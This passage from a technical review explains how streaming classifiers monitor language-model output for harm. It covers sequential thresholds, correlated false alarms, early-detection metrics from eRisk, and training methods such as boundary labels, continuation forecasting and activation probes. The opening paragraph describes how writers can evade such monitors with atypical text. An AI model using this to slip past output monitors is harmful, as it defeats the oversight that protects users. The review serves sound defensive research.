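Writers who try to avoid detection are a more serious problem. The average of 0.5 nats per sentence describes typical harmful text, but these writers can choose less typical sentences and may change them after being stopped. If the average falls to 0.1 nats, crossing the upper threshold takes nearly 70 sentences, and many texts will reach the lower threshold first. If it falls below zero, reading more makes the wrong verdict more likely. The guarantee of a 5% miss rate then no longer holds. The false-positive rate still holds as long as the estimates for harmless text are right, because it depends only on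 harmless text.

### Six hundred chances to be wrong

Wald's thresholds already allow for looking at the evidence again and again. A fixed threshold on a classifier's score does not. Take a classifier that wrongly flags a harmless prefix with a probability of just 0.0001 at each token. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless 600-token answers that it stopped would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%.

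To keep that share at 0.1%, the classifier could afford only about one false alarm in every 600,000 tokens.

In practice the errors are correlated, which changes how many answers they affect. At a false-positive rate of 0.0001 per token, a harmless 600-token answer contains 0.06 wrongly flagged tokens on average, however they are distributed. If each affected answer contains 20 of them, they affect 0.06 ÷ 20, or 0.3%, of answers. In the extreme case, where every token in an affected answer is flagged, they affect 0.01%. An operator therefore cannot work out the false-positive rate for whole answers from the rate per token, and has to measure it on complete harmless answers.

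Correlation also affects who bears the errors. Independent errors would interrupt everyone occasionally, but correlated errors tend to fall on the same kinds of text, so a nurse who asks about overdoses every day may be interrupted constantly while most people never are. Correlation also makes it less effective to wait for several flags in a row before acting. Requiring three in a row would filter out almost all independent false alarms, but not an error that lasts for 20 tokens.

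### Early alerts about depression

The longest-running measurements of early decisions on text come from eRisk, which has run competitions on shared data since 2017. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which programs look for signs of depression in Reddit users. A server releases each user's discussion threads one at a time, in chronological order. Each program has the same choice as a streaming classifier. After each thread, it can raise an alert, which is final, or wait and decide again after the next thread.

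The 2025 test covered 909 users, including 102 in the depression group. Twelve teams submitted 50 runs. The best run, from the team HIT-SCIR, had an F1 of 0.85, with 94% recall and 77% precision. Its median correct alert came after eight writings, although the average depressed user appeared in almost 400 threads. Eight other runs flagged nearly every user.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) gives the results of the following year's test, which had 523 users with up to 500 threads each. The best F1 was 0.83, with a median alert at round 9, and the runner-up reached 0.82 at round 4.

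These alerts come very early, partly for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot's answer. The label describes the person, so the first post counts as coming from a depressed user even if nothing in it suggests depression. The amount of text was also a clue, because Chiu's classifier received the word count as an input and, in its training data, depressed users had written about 2.6 times as much as the others by any given round.

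Chiu also tested whether a program can learn when to stop reading. A small network used the current probability of depression, its latest change, its highest value so far, the round number and the word count to determine whether to raise the alert. In cross-validation, its average error on a measure that penalises late alerts was 0.029, against 0.037 for a fixed threshold, but the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. On the official test, the difference was 0.01, and the fixed threshold's F1 was as good or better. The learned rule may help a little, but these results don't establish that.

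The false alarms were highly correlated from round to round. Chiu tried requiring one, two or three consecutive high-confidence rounds before an alert, which produced 17, 18 and 16 false alarms respectively among the 159 non-depressed users in the validation set. Nine of these users scored above 0.90 throughout. They were writing sympathetically about other people's depression or about their own past episodes, and waiting longer did not separate them from people who were currently depressed. A classifier for self-harm or violence would probably have similar trouble with counsellors and historians.

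Adding the posts of the other people in each thread helped more. When Chiu did this, precision on the official test rose from 71% to 80%, while recall fell from 66% to 65%. This gives some support to judging an answer together with the request, though the validation set showed no such gain.

Reading more text didn't always improve the results either. In the 2025 task, teams also ranked users by estimated risk as the threads arrived. In one run from the team UET-Psyche-Warriors, nine of the ten users ranked highest after one writing were depressed, compared with three of the top ten after 100 writings and none after 1,000. A real classifier may handle extra text badly, although an ideal one would do no worse with it. The problem was probably how that team computed its scores, since all of HIT-SCIR's top ten were depressed at every stage.

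### A price for lateness

F1 treats an alert at round 8 and an alert at round 300 as equally good. David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed the Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE, in 2016 to correct this. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the costs, where k is the number of writings read before the alert and o is a deadline the organisers choose:

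| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Depressed user, alert after k writings | 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)) |
| Depressed user, no alert | 1 |
| Other user, alert | the share of depressed users in the test set (0.129 in the first task) |
| Other user, no alert | 0 |

ERDE is the average cost per user, so lower is better. eRisk reports it for deadlines of 5 and 50 writings.

The exponential makes the penalty rise sharply around the deadline. With o = 50, the penalty for an alert is less than 0.0001 after 40 writings, 0.5 after 50, and almost as large as the penalty for a miss after 60. ERDE₅₀ therefore barely distinguishes an alert at round 8 from one at round 40. ERDE₅ has the opposite fault, because the penalty for an alert at round 8 is already 0.95.

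Some of the 2025 runs show what this does to the scores.

| Run | F1 | Median correct alert | ERDE₅ | ERDE₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, best F1 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| HU, best F1 | 0.75 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lotu-Ixa, best F1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Capy-team, flags practically everyone | 0.20 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, finds 1% of depressed users | 0.02 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

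On ERDE₅, the most accurate run is only slightly better than flagging everyone or almost no one. The metric penalizes false alarms lightly by design. If the same convention applied in 2025, each carried a penalty of 102 ÷ 909, or about 0.11, so flagging all 807 non-depressed users added only 0.10 to the average error. Flagging nobody would have added 0.11. A company whose classifier interrupts harmless conversations would be unlikely to accept so small a penalty for false alarms.

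Parapar and colleagues also object that a perfect system doesn't score zero and that the number is hard to interpret. They prefer a latency-weighted F1, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor that falls as the median delay grows. With a median delay of eight writings, a system keeps 97% of its F1, and with a delay of 69 it keeps 74%. On this measure, HIT-SCIR's best run scores 0.82 and Capy-team's stays at 0.20.

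Researchers disagree about how to measure the delay. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) argues against absolute counts, because some users write far more than others, and proposes using the percentage of a user's writings instead. The eRisk organisers reply that nobody knows in advance how much a person will write. The length of a chatbot's answer is also unknown while the model is still generating it.

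Another objection to ERDE is that it assumes the negative cases carry no risk. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a task in which every user was already at some risk, so the programs had to recognise when someone crossed a critical threshold. Most participants in the task did poorly on ERDE. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, supplements ERDE with the number of days between the onset of a risk state and its first detection. It also compares models at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

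Counting from onset suits streaming much better. If an answer turns harmful at token 400 and a classifier flags it at token 401, ERDE with a 50-token deadline, counted from the start of the text, would score this as a miss, although the classifier could hardly have reacted faster. Any classifier trained to minimise ERDE would be affected by the same flaw. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds a version of the measure into its training objective.

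### Sentences that mislead

Linguists have studied partial text within single sentences. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the first five words suggest that the professor noticed a grant. The next word, "gained", shows that "the grant" begins a new clause, and the full sentence means that the professor noticed the extra attention. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to an interpretation that later words rule out.

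According to *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), psychologists disagree about whether readers follow one analysis of a sentence at a time or keep several open at once. They also disagree about whether readers who discover that their analysis is wrong repair it or start again.

Program designers face a similar choice. A program that labels each word once, from left to right, can never correct a wrong label on "the grant". Designers can instead run a model built for complete sentences on each longer prefix, as Guardrails AI did with its chunks, and replace the old labels with the new ones. Linguists call this restart-incremental processing. It takes much more computation, since rereading a 600-token text from the beginning at every token means processing 180,300 tokens.

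### How often the labels change

*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) tested five networks, including BERT, on ten English datasets. Six datasets required a label for every word, such as its part of speech, and four required one label for the whole sentence, such as whether a review is positive. The networks learned from complete sentences and then received growing prefixes. Madureira and Schlangen compared the output on each prefix with the same network's output on the complete sentence, which separates the effect of missing words from mistakes the network makes even with the complete sentence.

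Their main measure, edit overhead, is the share of label assignments that turned out to be unnecessary. If the label of a sentence changes once, the overhead is 0.5, because one of the two assignments was unnecessary. They also tried delaying each label until one or two more words had arrived, and training the network on sentences cut off at random points. The results for BERT were:

| Task | No delay | One word | Two words | No delay, trained on cut sentences |
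|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Purpose of an air-travel query | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Most of BERT's instability in tagging parts of speech came from its training. An older network that also used the words on both sides of each word had an overhead of only 0.08 on the same sentences. Training BERT on truncated sentences lowered its overhead to 0.05 and reduced its accuracy on complete sentences only slightly, from 97.9% to 97.7%. The English sentences were therefore much less ambiguous than they had seemed from BERT's first results.

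For sentiment, by contrast, training on cut sentences reduced the overhead only to 0.45, and adding a two-word delay brought it to 0.23. A sentiment label depends on the whole sentence, and the decisive word may come last. Harm is more like sentiment than parts of speech in this respect. Some of the improvement from the delay is automatic, because a label that the program never output can't count as an edit.

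In another experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed each prefix, so that BERT always received a full sentence. The invented endings had almost nothing in common with the real ones, yet the overhead for parts of speech fell from 0.52 to 0.07. Apparently BERT mainly needed input that resembled a complete sentence. The invented endings generally worsened results for whole-sentence labels. The overhead of a simple left-to-right network rose from 0.48 to 0.77 on the travel queries, though BERT's fell to 0.38. A single guessed ending can bias the label towards a sentence that nobody wrote. Forecasting harm also relies on continuations, but it averages over many of them, and today's models predict text far better than GPT-2 did.

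Labels changed more often in sentences that the network eventually got wrong. Madureira and Schlangen tried to use this as a warning signal but did not succeed.

Later work from the same group, *TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023), tested whether a program could reread only when necessary. It combined a fast left-to-right network with a slower one that can revise everything, and trained a controller to decide when to use the slower one. On seven datasets, this system was about 4.5 times as fast as rereading every prefix, with slightly lower accuracy on complete sentences. Waiting for one extra word generally helped, but waiting for a second didn't always help further.

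In *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023) counted how often models revised earlier labels. A network that reread the whole prefix at each step changed at least one earlier label at 7.8% of steps when recognising names, 19.3% when tagging parts of speech and 21.2% when filling slots (picking out details such as a date from a request). With TAPIR's controller, the figures were between 2.6% and 9.7%, depending on the task and version. Only about half of TAPIR's edits concerned recent words, so a short delay could have prevented only some of them. In slot filling, about a fifth of the edits came at the last word.

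The 2020 experiments suggested that most changes affect the latest one or two labels. The two findings are compatible because TAPIR waits before rereading, which avoids many of the quick changes, so a larger share of the remaining changes affect more distant labels.

*When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) measured how far BERT's internal representation of a word moved as each later word arrived, on a scale where 0 means no change. In one set of ordinary sentences, the first later word moved it by 0.38 on average, the second by 0.09 and the seventh by 0.03. In garden-path sentences, the words that resolved the ambiguity moved the representation of the misleading verb by about 0.15, three or four times the usual change at that distance, as BERT corrected its initial wrong analysis.

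### Ambiguity that lasts longer than a sentence

At 50 tokens a second, a delay of a few words adds less than a tenth of a second, and it is enough to distinguish "assassin" from "assassin bug". The parsing experiments suggest that a streaming classifier that scores every token as soon as it arrives loses some stability and gains almost no speed.

But the experiments provide little evidence about ambiguities that take longer to resolve, because the 2024 study covered only those that later words resolve within three or four tokens. English grammar often forces a quick resolution, since a sentence needs a verb and each noun needs a role, but it doesn't require writers to reveal their purpose. A sentence claiming that NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio is grammatically complete, and a correction may follow in the next sentence, three paragraphs later, or not at all. Someone who asks how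 a lock works may be a locksmith or a burglar, and the rest of the conversation may not show which.

Kahardipraja and colleagues left whole-sentence labels out of their experiments because a program can revise such a label simply by predicting it again after each word. A streaming harm classifier revises its score in the same way, but it can't revise an action that the score has already triggered.

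Designers of spoken dialogue systems can more easily correct an early mistake. *SayWhen* (2026), a study of when a speech system should commit itself on partial input, describes three approaches used in earlier systems. Some systems acted only once their analysis was stable, some started an action early and replaced it if a later revision required it, and some filled the time with words that committed them to very little. An operator who holds back a chunk of text until a check is complete is using the first approach. The second works badly for harmful text that the user has already read.

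The parsing researchers' method of training on cut sentences transfers only in part to harm classification. They could cut a sentence anywhere and keep their existing word labels, because "Grant" is still a noun when the rest of the sentence is missing. But a label for a whole text may be wrong for its prefix, since a harmful answer can have a harmless opening. A developer who wants to train a classifier to recognise harm in a prefix therefore first needs labels that are correct for the prefix.

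## How are classifiers trained to score unfinished output?

Most developers of streaming classifiers start with finished answers that people or language models have labelled harmful or harmless. They differ in how they use that label to train the classifier at points partway through the answer, such as token 20 or token 200.

In an example from Li and colleagues, an answer begins by saying that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and gives determined readers a step-by-step guide. Suppose this answer is 600 tokens long and the harmless opening takes up the first 60. Suppose the training data also contain a harmless answer to the same request, with the same length and opening, that goes on to discuss conservation. A classifier must give the two openings the same scores, and the training method largely determines what those scores are.

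Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. Nearly all the systems described here use a loss called binary cross-entropy (BCE). For a text with score s, the loss is −ln s if the text is labeled harmful and −ln(1 − s) if it is labeled harmless. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is harmful and 2.3 if it is harmless.

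### The final label at every token

The simplest method gives every prefix the label of the finished answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Constitutional Classifiers* to train an earlier generation of Anthropic's streaming classifiers. They listed permitted categories of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Because the researchers had specified which kind of text they wanted, they didn't need people to label each answer. Translating and paraphrasing the examples produced more training data with the same labels.

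The classifier is itself a language model with an extra output that gives a harm score at each token. For an answer of T tokens with the final label y, the loss is

L = λ · L_next + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T),

where p_t is the prediction after t tokens. L_next measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and λ sets the weight of that term. Its purpose is to keep the model from fitting the training labels too closely.

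In the poaching example, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one answer and harmless in the other. If the classifier gives an opening token a score of s, the combined loss at that token is −ln s − ln(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.5. More generally, the best score for a shared prefix is the fraction of training answers starting with it that are harmful. The objection that this method marks words such as "The" as unsafe is true of individual labels, but the classifier learns the average of those labels.

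A classifier trained on final labels in effect forecasts whether an answer will turn out to be harmful, based on how the training answers continued. If half the training answers are harmful, a neutral opening will score far higher than its risk in live traffic. An operator therefore has to choose the threshold using conversations more typical of live traffic, as Sharma and colleagues did with limits on the false-positive rate.

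They also used a running maximum, in which p_t is the highest score at any token up to t. This matches how the classifier works in practice, because a low score later on cannot undo a stop. It also changes what the classifier learns about openings. Suppose it gives each of the first k tokens the score u, recognises the poaching guide as soon as it begins, and never scores the rest of the harmless answer above u. In the harmful answer, a low u adds to the loss only at the k opening tokens. In the harmless answer, u remains the maximum until the end, so it adds to the loss at all n tokens. The total is approximately

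−k ln u − n ln(1 − u),

which is lowest at u = k ÷ (k + n). With k = 60 and n = 600, the best score for the opening falls from 0.5 to 0.09. If the shared opening were 300 tokens long, it would be 0.33.

Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance. But it can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects how the classifier changes. They therefore introduced it gradually:

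p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t).

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through training it is 2/3, so if a token scores 0.2 after an earlier peak of 0.8, the loss uses 0.6 in place of 0.2.

### Labels for single words

Li and colleagues instead labelled the harm inside each answer to train their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor. They first tried two ways of finding the harmful words. In one, they ran each harmful answer through a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, then marked every token whose probability differed by more than 0.5. In the other, they had GPT-4o-mini make the answer harmless by deleting words, then marked the deleted words. They inspected the results and found neither method reliable.

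They settled on the cruder rule described earlier, which marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence. In a trial with a small model, the part-of-speech labels gave a macro F1 of 97.9, against 92.8 for the deletion method and 89.9 for the comparison of probabilities. The trial scored verdicts on whole answers, so it shows that the labels are useful for training but not that they identify the right words.

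The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_whole + β · L_logic.

L_tok compares the score of each token with its label. L_whole does the same for a verdict on the complete answer, which a second output computes at the last token. The developers remove this output after training. L_logic connects the two kinds of verdict. If w is the score of the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token, then

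L_logic = −ln(1 − w + w · m).

Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9. The term is 1.27 if no token scores above 0.2, but only 0.05 if one token scores 0.95. The term therefore strongly pushes the classifier to give at least one token a high score in an answer that it judges harmful.

Li and colleagues also want every token in a harmless answer to count as harmless, but this formula barely enforces that. When w = 0.1 and m = 0.9, a clear contradiction, the term is only 0.01. Consistent with this, removing the term lowered recall on harmful answers by roughly five to six points at all three model sizes, while precision on harmful answers rose at two of them. Preventing false alarms therefore depends mostly on the token labels.

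These labels work well for the poaching answer. Its opening sentences are harmless, so the rule labels their words harmless and the classifier learns to give them low scores. The rule can still mislabel words within a harmful sentence. In "Martin is a complete and utter fool", it labels "Martin", "complete" and "utter" harmful along with "fool", although the same words would be harmless before "gentleman". Because each word takes its label from its sentence rather than from the whole answer, these errors usually affect only a few words before the harm appears.

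The data may also contain too few difficult harmless answers. The researchers kept a harmless answer only if the labelling model had found no harmful sentence in it. They started with 29,564 harmless answers and ended with 16,245, so this filter apparently removed almost half. It would have removed answers that quote an insult or state a false claim before correcting it, which a streaming classifier is likely to stop too early.

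### Finding the boundary

Boundary detection needs each harmful answer to be labeled with the one token at which the text becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how Alibaba's Qwen team found these tokens automatically for its streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The developers take an answer already labelled harmful and cut it after each token. Several language models complete each prefix, and a full-text classifier judges the results. The prefix passes this first test if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial. The developers chose 85% because it matched human judgments well in pilot experiments. A large language model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The boundary b is the first token at which both tests agree:

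b = the smallest t for which at least 85% of completions of y₁…y_t are harmful and y₁…y_t is harmful as it stands.

Tokens before b get the label "safe", while b and all later tokens get the label of the whole answer. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all tokens, with an extra term for the type of harm wherever the label isn't "safe".

The second test is there because language models may continue a harmless text in a harmful way. If the user has asked for a poaching guide, most continuations of the opening about the law might include that guide. The judge would still find nothing harmful in the opening's 60 tokens, so the classifier learns to label them safe.

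The first test can also remove the opposite error, a boundary placed too early. Suppose an answer begins with the claim that NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio. A judge might call this sentence harmful by itself, but if a quarter of the continuations correct it, only 75% are harmful. That is below the 85% threshold, so the boundary must come later. The 85% rule is a looser, statistical version of the bad prefix, since it allows up to 15% of the sampled continuations to be acceptable.

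A third label, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. To assign it, the developers split their data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models quicker to flag text than others. The models trained on one half then judged the other, and the developers labelled a text controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed. That disagreement may reflect a real difference between policies or just a difficult text.

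The automatic labels place each boundary at a single token, but that exact position is hard to verify. According to the report, human annotators often disagree about individual tokens, so its test data identify only the first harmful sentence.

### Averaging possible endings

Kavumba and colleagues also sample continuations to train their forecasting system, StreamGuard, but they keep the average score instead of looking for a boundary. The training target is an estimate of the expected value V defined earlier:

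v_t = (1/M) × the sum of O(x, y₁…y_t followed by continuation m), for m = 1 to M,

where O is the judge's score for a completed answer. M is 16 in the main version, with four continuations from each of four Llama and Qwen models. The judge is a full-text version of Qwen3Guard. At the last token, the target is the answer's own label.

Suppose 10 of the 16 continuations of the poaching opening contain a guide, and the judge scores those 1 and the others 0. The target is then 0.63, whether the opening comes from the harmful answer or the harmless one. Cross-entropy also works with fractional targets and is lowest when the classifier's score equals the target.

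Training on final labels estimates a similar average, but from only one continuation per training answer. If the true probability of harm is 0.63, one continuation gives a target of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The average of 16 independent continuations has a standard deviation of 0.12. Sampling several continuations therefore helps most with long prefixes, which rarely occur in more than one training answer.

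Kavumba and colleagues tested other ways to combine the 16 scores. In the table, "on time" means the classifier flagged a harmful answer by the end of the sentence in which annotators marked the first harm. The false-positive rates come from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

| Training target | Target if 10 of 16 are harmful | On time | Missed | False-positive rate |
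|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 1 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 0 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The maximum overstates the risk of an opening because a single harmful continuation sets the target to 1. If 5% of an opening's continuations are harmful, at least one of 16 will be harmful 56% of the time. The minimum understates the risk, and will be 0 just as often when 95% of the continuations are harmful. The mean is the only one of the three that estimates the probability that a continuation is harmful, and it also gave the best overall F1 on finished answers.

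Which model wrote the continuations mattered about as much. Classifiers trained on Llama 3 8B's continuations alone flagged 93.8% of harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% for those trained on Qwen2.5 7B's alone. Their false-positive rates were 5.2% and 4.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Using continuations from several models makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them.

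Sampling 16 continuations at every token of a 600-token answer would require 9,600 continuations, so the researchers reduced the number of prefixes they labelled. In one version they sampled at only about every eighth token, which would reduce the total to about 1,200, and the average F1 on finished answers remained at 81.9. They also sampled continuations only for unsafe requests, because all the unsafe answers in their data came from those requests.

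The resulting labels are attached to pieces of text rather than numbered tokens, so developers can reuse them for a classifier that divides text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues did this with models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

### Reading the model's activations

All the classifiers described so far use a separate language model to read the text. But the model that writes the answer has already processed the conversation. At each token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which can contain information about harm. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

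The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic combines the activations from all layers into one long list, ψ_t, and calculates

z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

W contains one weight for each activation, and training sets both W and b. The result, z_t, is a logit, which the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t)) converts into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and higher logits mean harm is more likely.

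For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues labeled each exchange with a score from a larger classifier, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the available data, and adding more did not improve it.

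#### Smoothing the scores

A single token can produce a high logit by chance. During training, the researchers therefore replace each logit with the average of the latest 16. Suppose one token has a logit of +8 and the other fifteen have −1. The average is

(8 − 15) ÷ 16 = −0.44,

which corresponds to a score of 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the text passes, although the one token alone would have scored 0.9997. If four tokens have +8 and twelve have −1, the average is

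(32 − 12) ÷ 16 = +1.25,

or a score of 0.78, and the classifier flags the text. Two tokens at +8 would be just enough, with an average of +0.13.

Smoothing delays detection of weaker signals. If the logits change from −1 to +1 when the harm begins, the average over a 16-token window doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best in the researchers' tests, while much shorter or longer ones let more harmful exchanges through.

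In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. Each update adds a fixed fraction of the new logit to the remaining fraction of the old average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 logits. If the fixed fraction is 1/16 and the average starts at −1, one token with a logit of +8 raises the average to −0.44, as before, and four in a row raise it to +1.05.

Qwen3Guard-Stream filters out isolated errors more simply, by flagging an answer only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as harmful. Both tokens must score above the threshold, whereas with averaging, one very high logit can make up for a slightly low one.

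#### Weighting the loss

The second change concerns harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that ordinary cross-entropy would push the score of a shared opening toward 0.5 if half of the answers turned out to be harmful. They therefore gave each position t in an answer a different weight in the loss:

w_t = e^(z̄_t ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of e^(z̄ ÷ τ) over all positions in the answer,

L = the sum of w_t · BCE(y, score at t).

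Here z̄_t is the smoothed logit, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high logits. With a very large τ, all positions would count almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose the probe gives the poaching opening a smoothed logit of −4 and the guide +4. Each position in the opening then has e^(−8), or about 1/3,000, of the weight of a position in the guide. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no increase in training loss, even though the answer is labeled harmful.

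A false alarm in the harmless answer is penalized far more heavily. Suppose the smoothed logit is −4 everywhere except at five positions, where it rises to +4. With equal weights, those five positions would carry less than 1% of the total weight in the loss, but here they carry about 96%. This weighting suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

The probe cannot reduce its loss by scoring every position as harmless. If every position in a harmful answer has a logit of −4, the weights are equal and the loss is about 4. To lower the loss, the probe has to give a high score somewhere in the answer. The loss does not specify where, so the probe learns the best position during training.

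The weighting and the smoothing each reduced the number of harmful exchanges the probe missed, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the running maximum and the gradual version that Sharma and colleagues had used.

The probe thus behaves much like a boundary detector, even though nobody labelled any boundaries. But its score no longer measures the probability of a harmful ending. The poaching opening may score 0.02 even if half of the training answers that begin this way turn harmful, so a forecast would be more useful than this probe to an operator who wants an early warning.

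### Memories, ready-made features and second checks

Other developers have changed the part that reads the activations. According to *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier system ShieldHead uses a three-layer network with 92 million parameters and reads only the final-layer activations at the latest token.

Kelp has 20 million parameters and adds a memory. At each token, a small network combines the new activations with a summary of what came before, and learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep. The system also extrapolates from the latest change in the memory to anticipate rising risk. In live use, the extrapolation adds only 1/2,048 of that change, so it can have little effect.

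Kelp needs only one label per answer. Training always labels the first ten tokens harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, the loss penalises abrupt changes in the score and any fall in the probability of harm. For the poaching answer, this training produces a low score at the start and a high one at the end, but the labels don't show where the score should rise. An answer that begins with an insult gets up to ten wrong labels. The penalty for falling scores also makes it harder for the classifier to lower its score after a correction.

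*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a new classifier. It uses the activations of an existing full-text classifier, on the theory that the classifier must gather evidence of harm as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder makes this evidence easier to isolate by separating the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Developers can often reuse an autoencoder already published for the classifier's base model.

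To find the relevant features, the researchers record how strongly each one responds at its peak in a set of safe and unsafe examples. The rating of a feature is

(average in unsafe examples − average in safe examples) ÷ (the sum of the two standard deviations).

If a feature averages 3 in unsafe examples and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, its rating is 2. The system typically keeps the 32 features with the highest ratings. At each token, it multiplies each feature's strength by its rating and adds the results. The researchers call the method "training-free", but it still needs labelled examples to choose the features, and the classifier and autoencoder must already be trained.

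*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that classifiers tend to stop an answer at an alarming word such as "overdose" even when the answer is about prevention. The system reads only text. When its token-level classifier flags possible harm, a second check predicts a summary of what is likely to follow, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both the classifier and the second check label it harmful. The second check can remove false alarms, but it can't catch harm that the classifier missed.

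To train the second check, the researchers cut answers at random points and had GPT-4o summarize the likely continuation and explain whether it was safe. Another language model compared the summaries with the real continuations, and the researchers discarded poor matches. This moves most of the forecasting from training to live use, where the system predicts a continuation only after a flag.

The researchers also tried to improve the first classifier with the examples of reasoning. A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes a model's weights. They keep only the part of the reasoning gradient that lies along the gradient from ordinary token labels, then add it to that gradient. The reasoning examples can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse a training step, but can't otherwise change its direction. Any benefit to the first classifier must come from the size of its training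 steps or from the additional token labels.

### Labels, computation and access

The five main methods place their costs in different parts of the process.

| Method | Labels | Main computing cost | Access to the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label at every token (Sharma and colleagues) | One per answer | A separate language model in live use | Text only |
| Word labels (Li and colleagues) | One per answer and one per sentence, with word labels added automatically | Labelling every sentence, then a separate model in live use | Text only |
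| Boundary detection (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | One per answer and one boundary per harmful answer | Continuations and judgments at every token, then a separate model in live use | Text only |
| Forecasting (Kavumba and colleagues) | One per answer and a harm score for each sampled continuation | 16 continuations at each selected prefix, then a separate model in live use | Text only |
| Linear probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | One per exchange | Very little in live use | Activations |

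Developers pay for sampling continuations once, before the classifier goes into service, while the operator pays to run a separate model on every token of every answer. A company with heavy traffic may therefore care more about the size of its classifier than about the cost of the labels.

Probes take the least compute to run, but only someone with access to the model's activations can use them. A business that rents a model through an online service usually receives only text. A probe trained on one model's activations also doesn't carry over directly to another model, so developers generally have to train a new one when the model changes. Classifiers that read text can keep working, although their forecasts may become less accurate if the new model continues the same openings differently.

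A policy change affects every method. Sharma and colleagues could edit their written lists and generate new examples. Developers who use boundaries or forecasts need a judge that follows the new policy and must then redo the judgments. Fang and colleagues present their method as a faster alternative because choosing new features requires only new examples of safe and unsafe text. But the underlying classifier must already be able to recognise the newly forbidden content.

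Methods that rely on an automatic judge also inherit its mistakes. Qwen3Guard's full-text classifier helped label the training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard, and NExT-Guard is based on its activations. Wang and colleagues built FreoStream on the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and used the largest version to label its tokens. When these four systems agree that an answer is harmful, they may agree only because they all depend on Qwen3Guard.

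## How accurate and how timely are these classifiers?

Researchers usually test a streaming classifier by replaying finished answers to it, one token at a time. They count an answer as judged harmful if the classifier flags it at any point, then compare that judgment with the answer's label. The resulting F1 score can be compared with that of a full-text classifier, but it doesn't show when the classifier flagged each answer. Measuring that requires a separate test, using answers marked with the point where the harm begins.

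### Accuracy on whole answers

Alibaba built full-text and streaming versions of Qwen3Guard in the same three sizes and tested them on the same data, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The table shows average F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* for classifying models' answers, with the full-text score first and the streaming score second.

| Answers | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
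|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Chinese | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
| Multilingual | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

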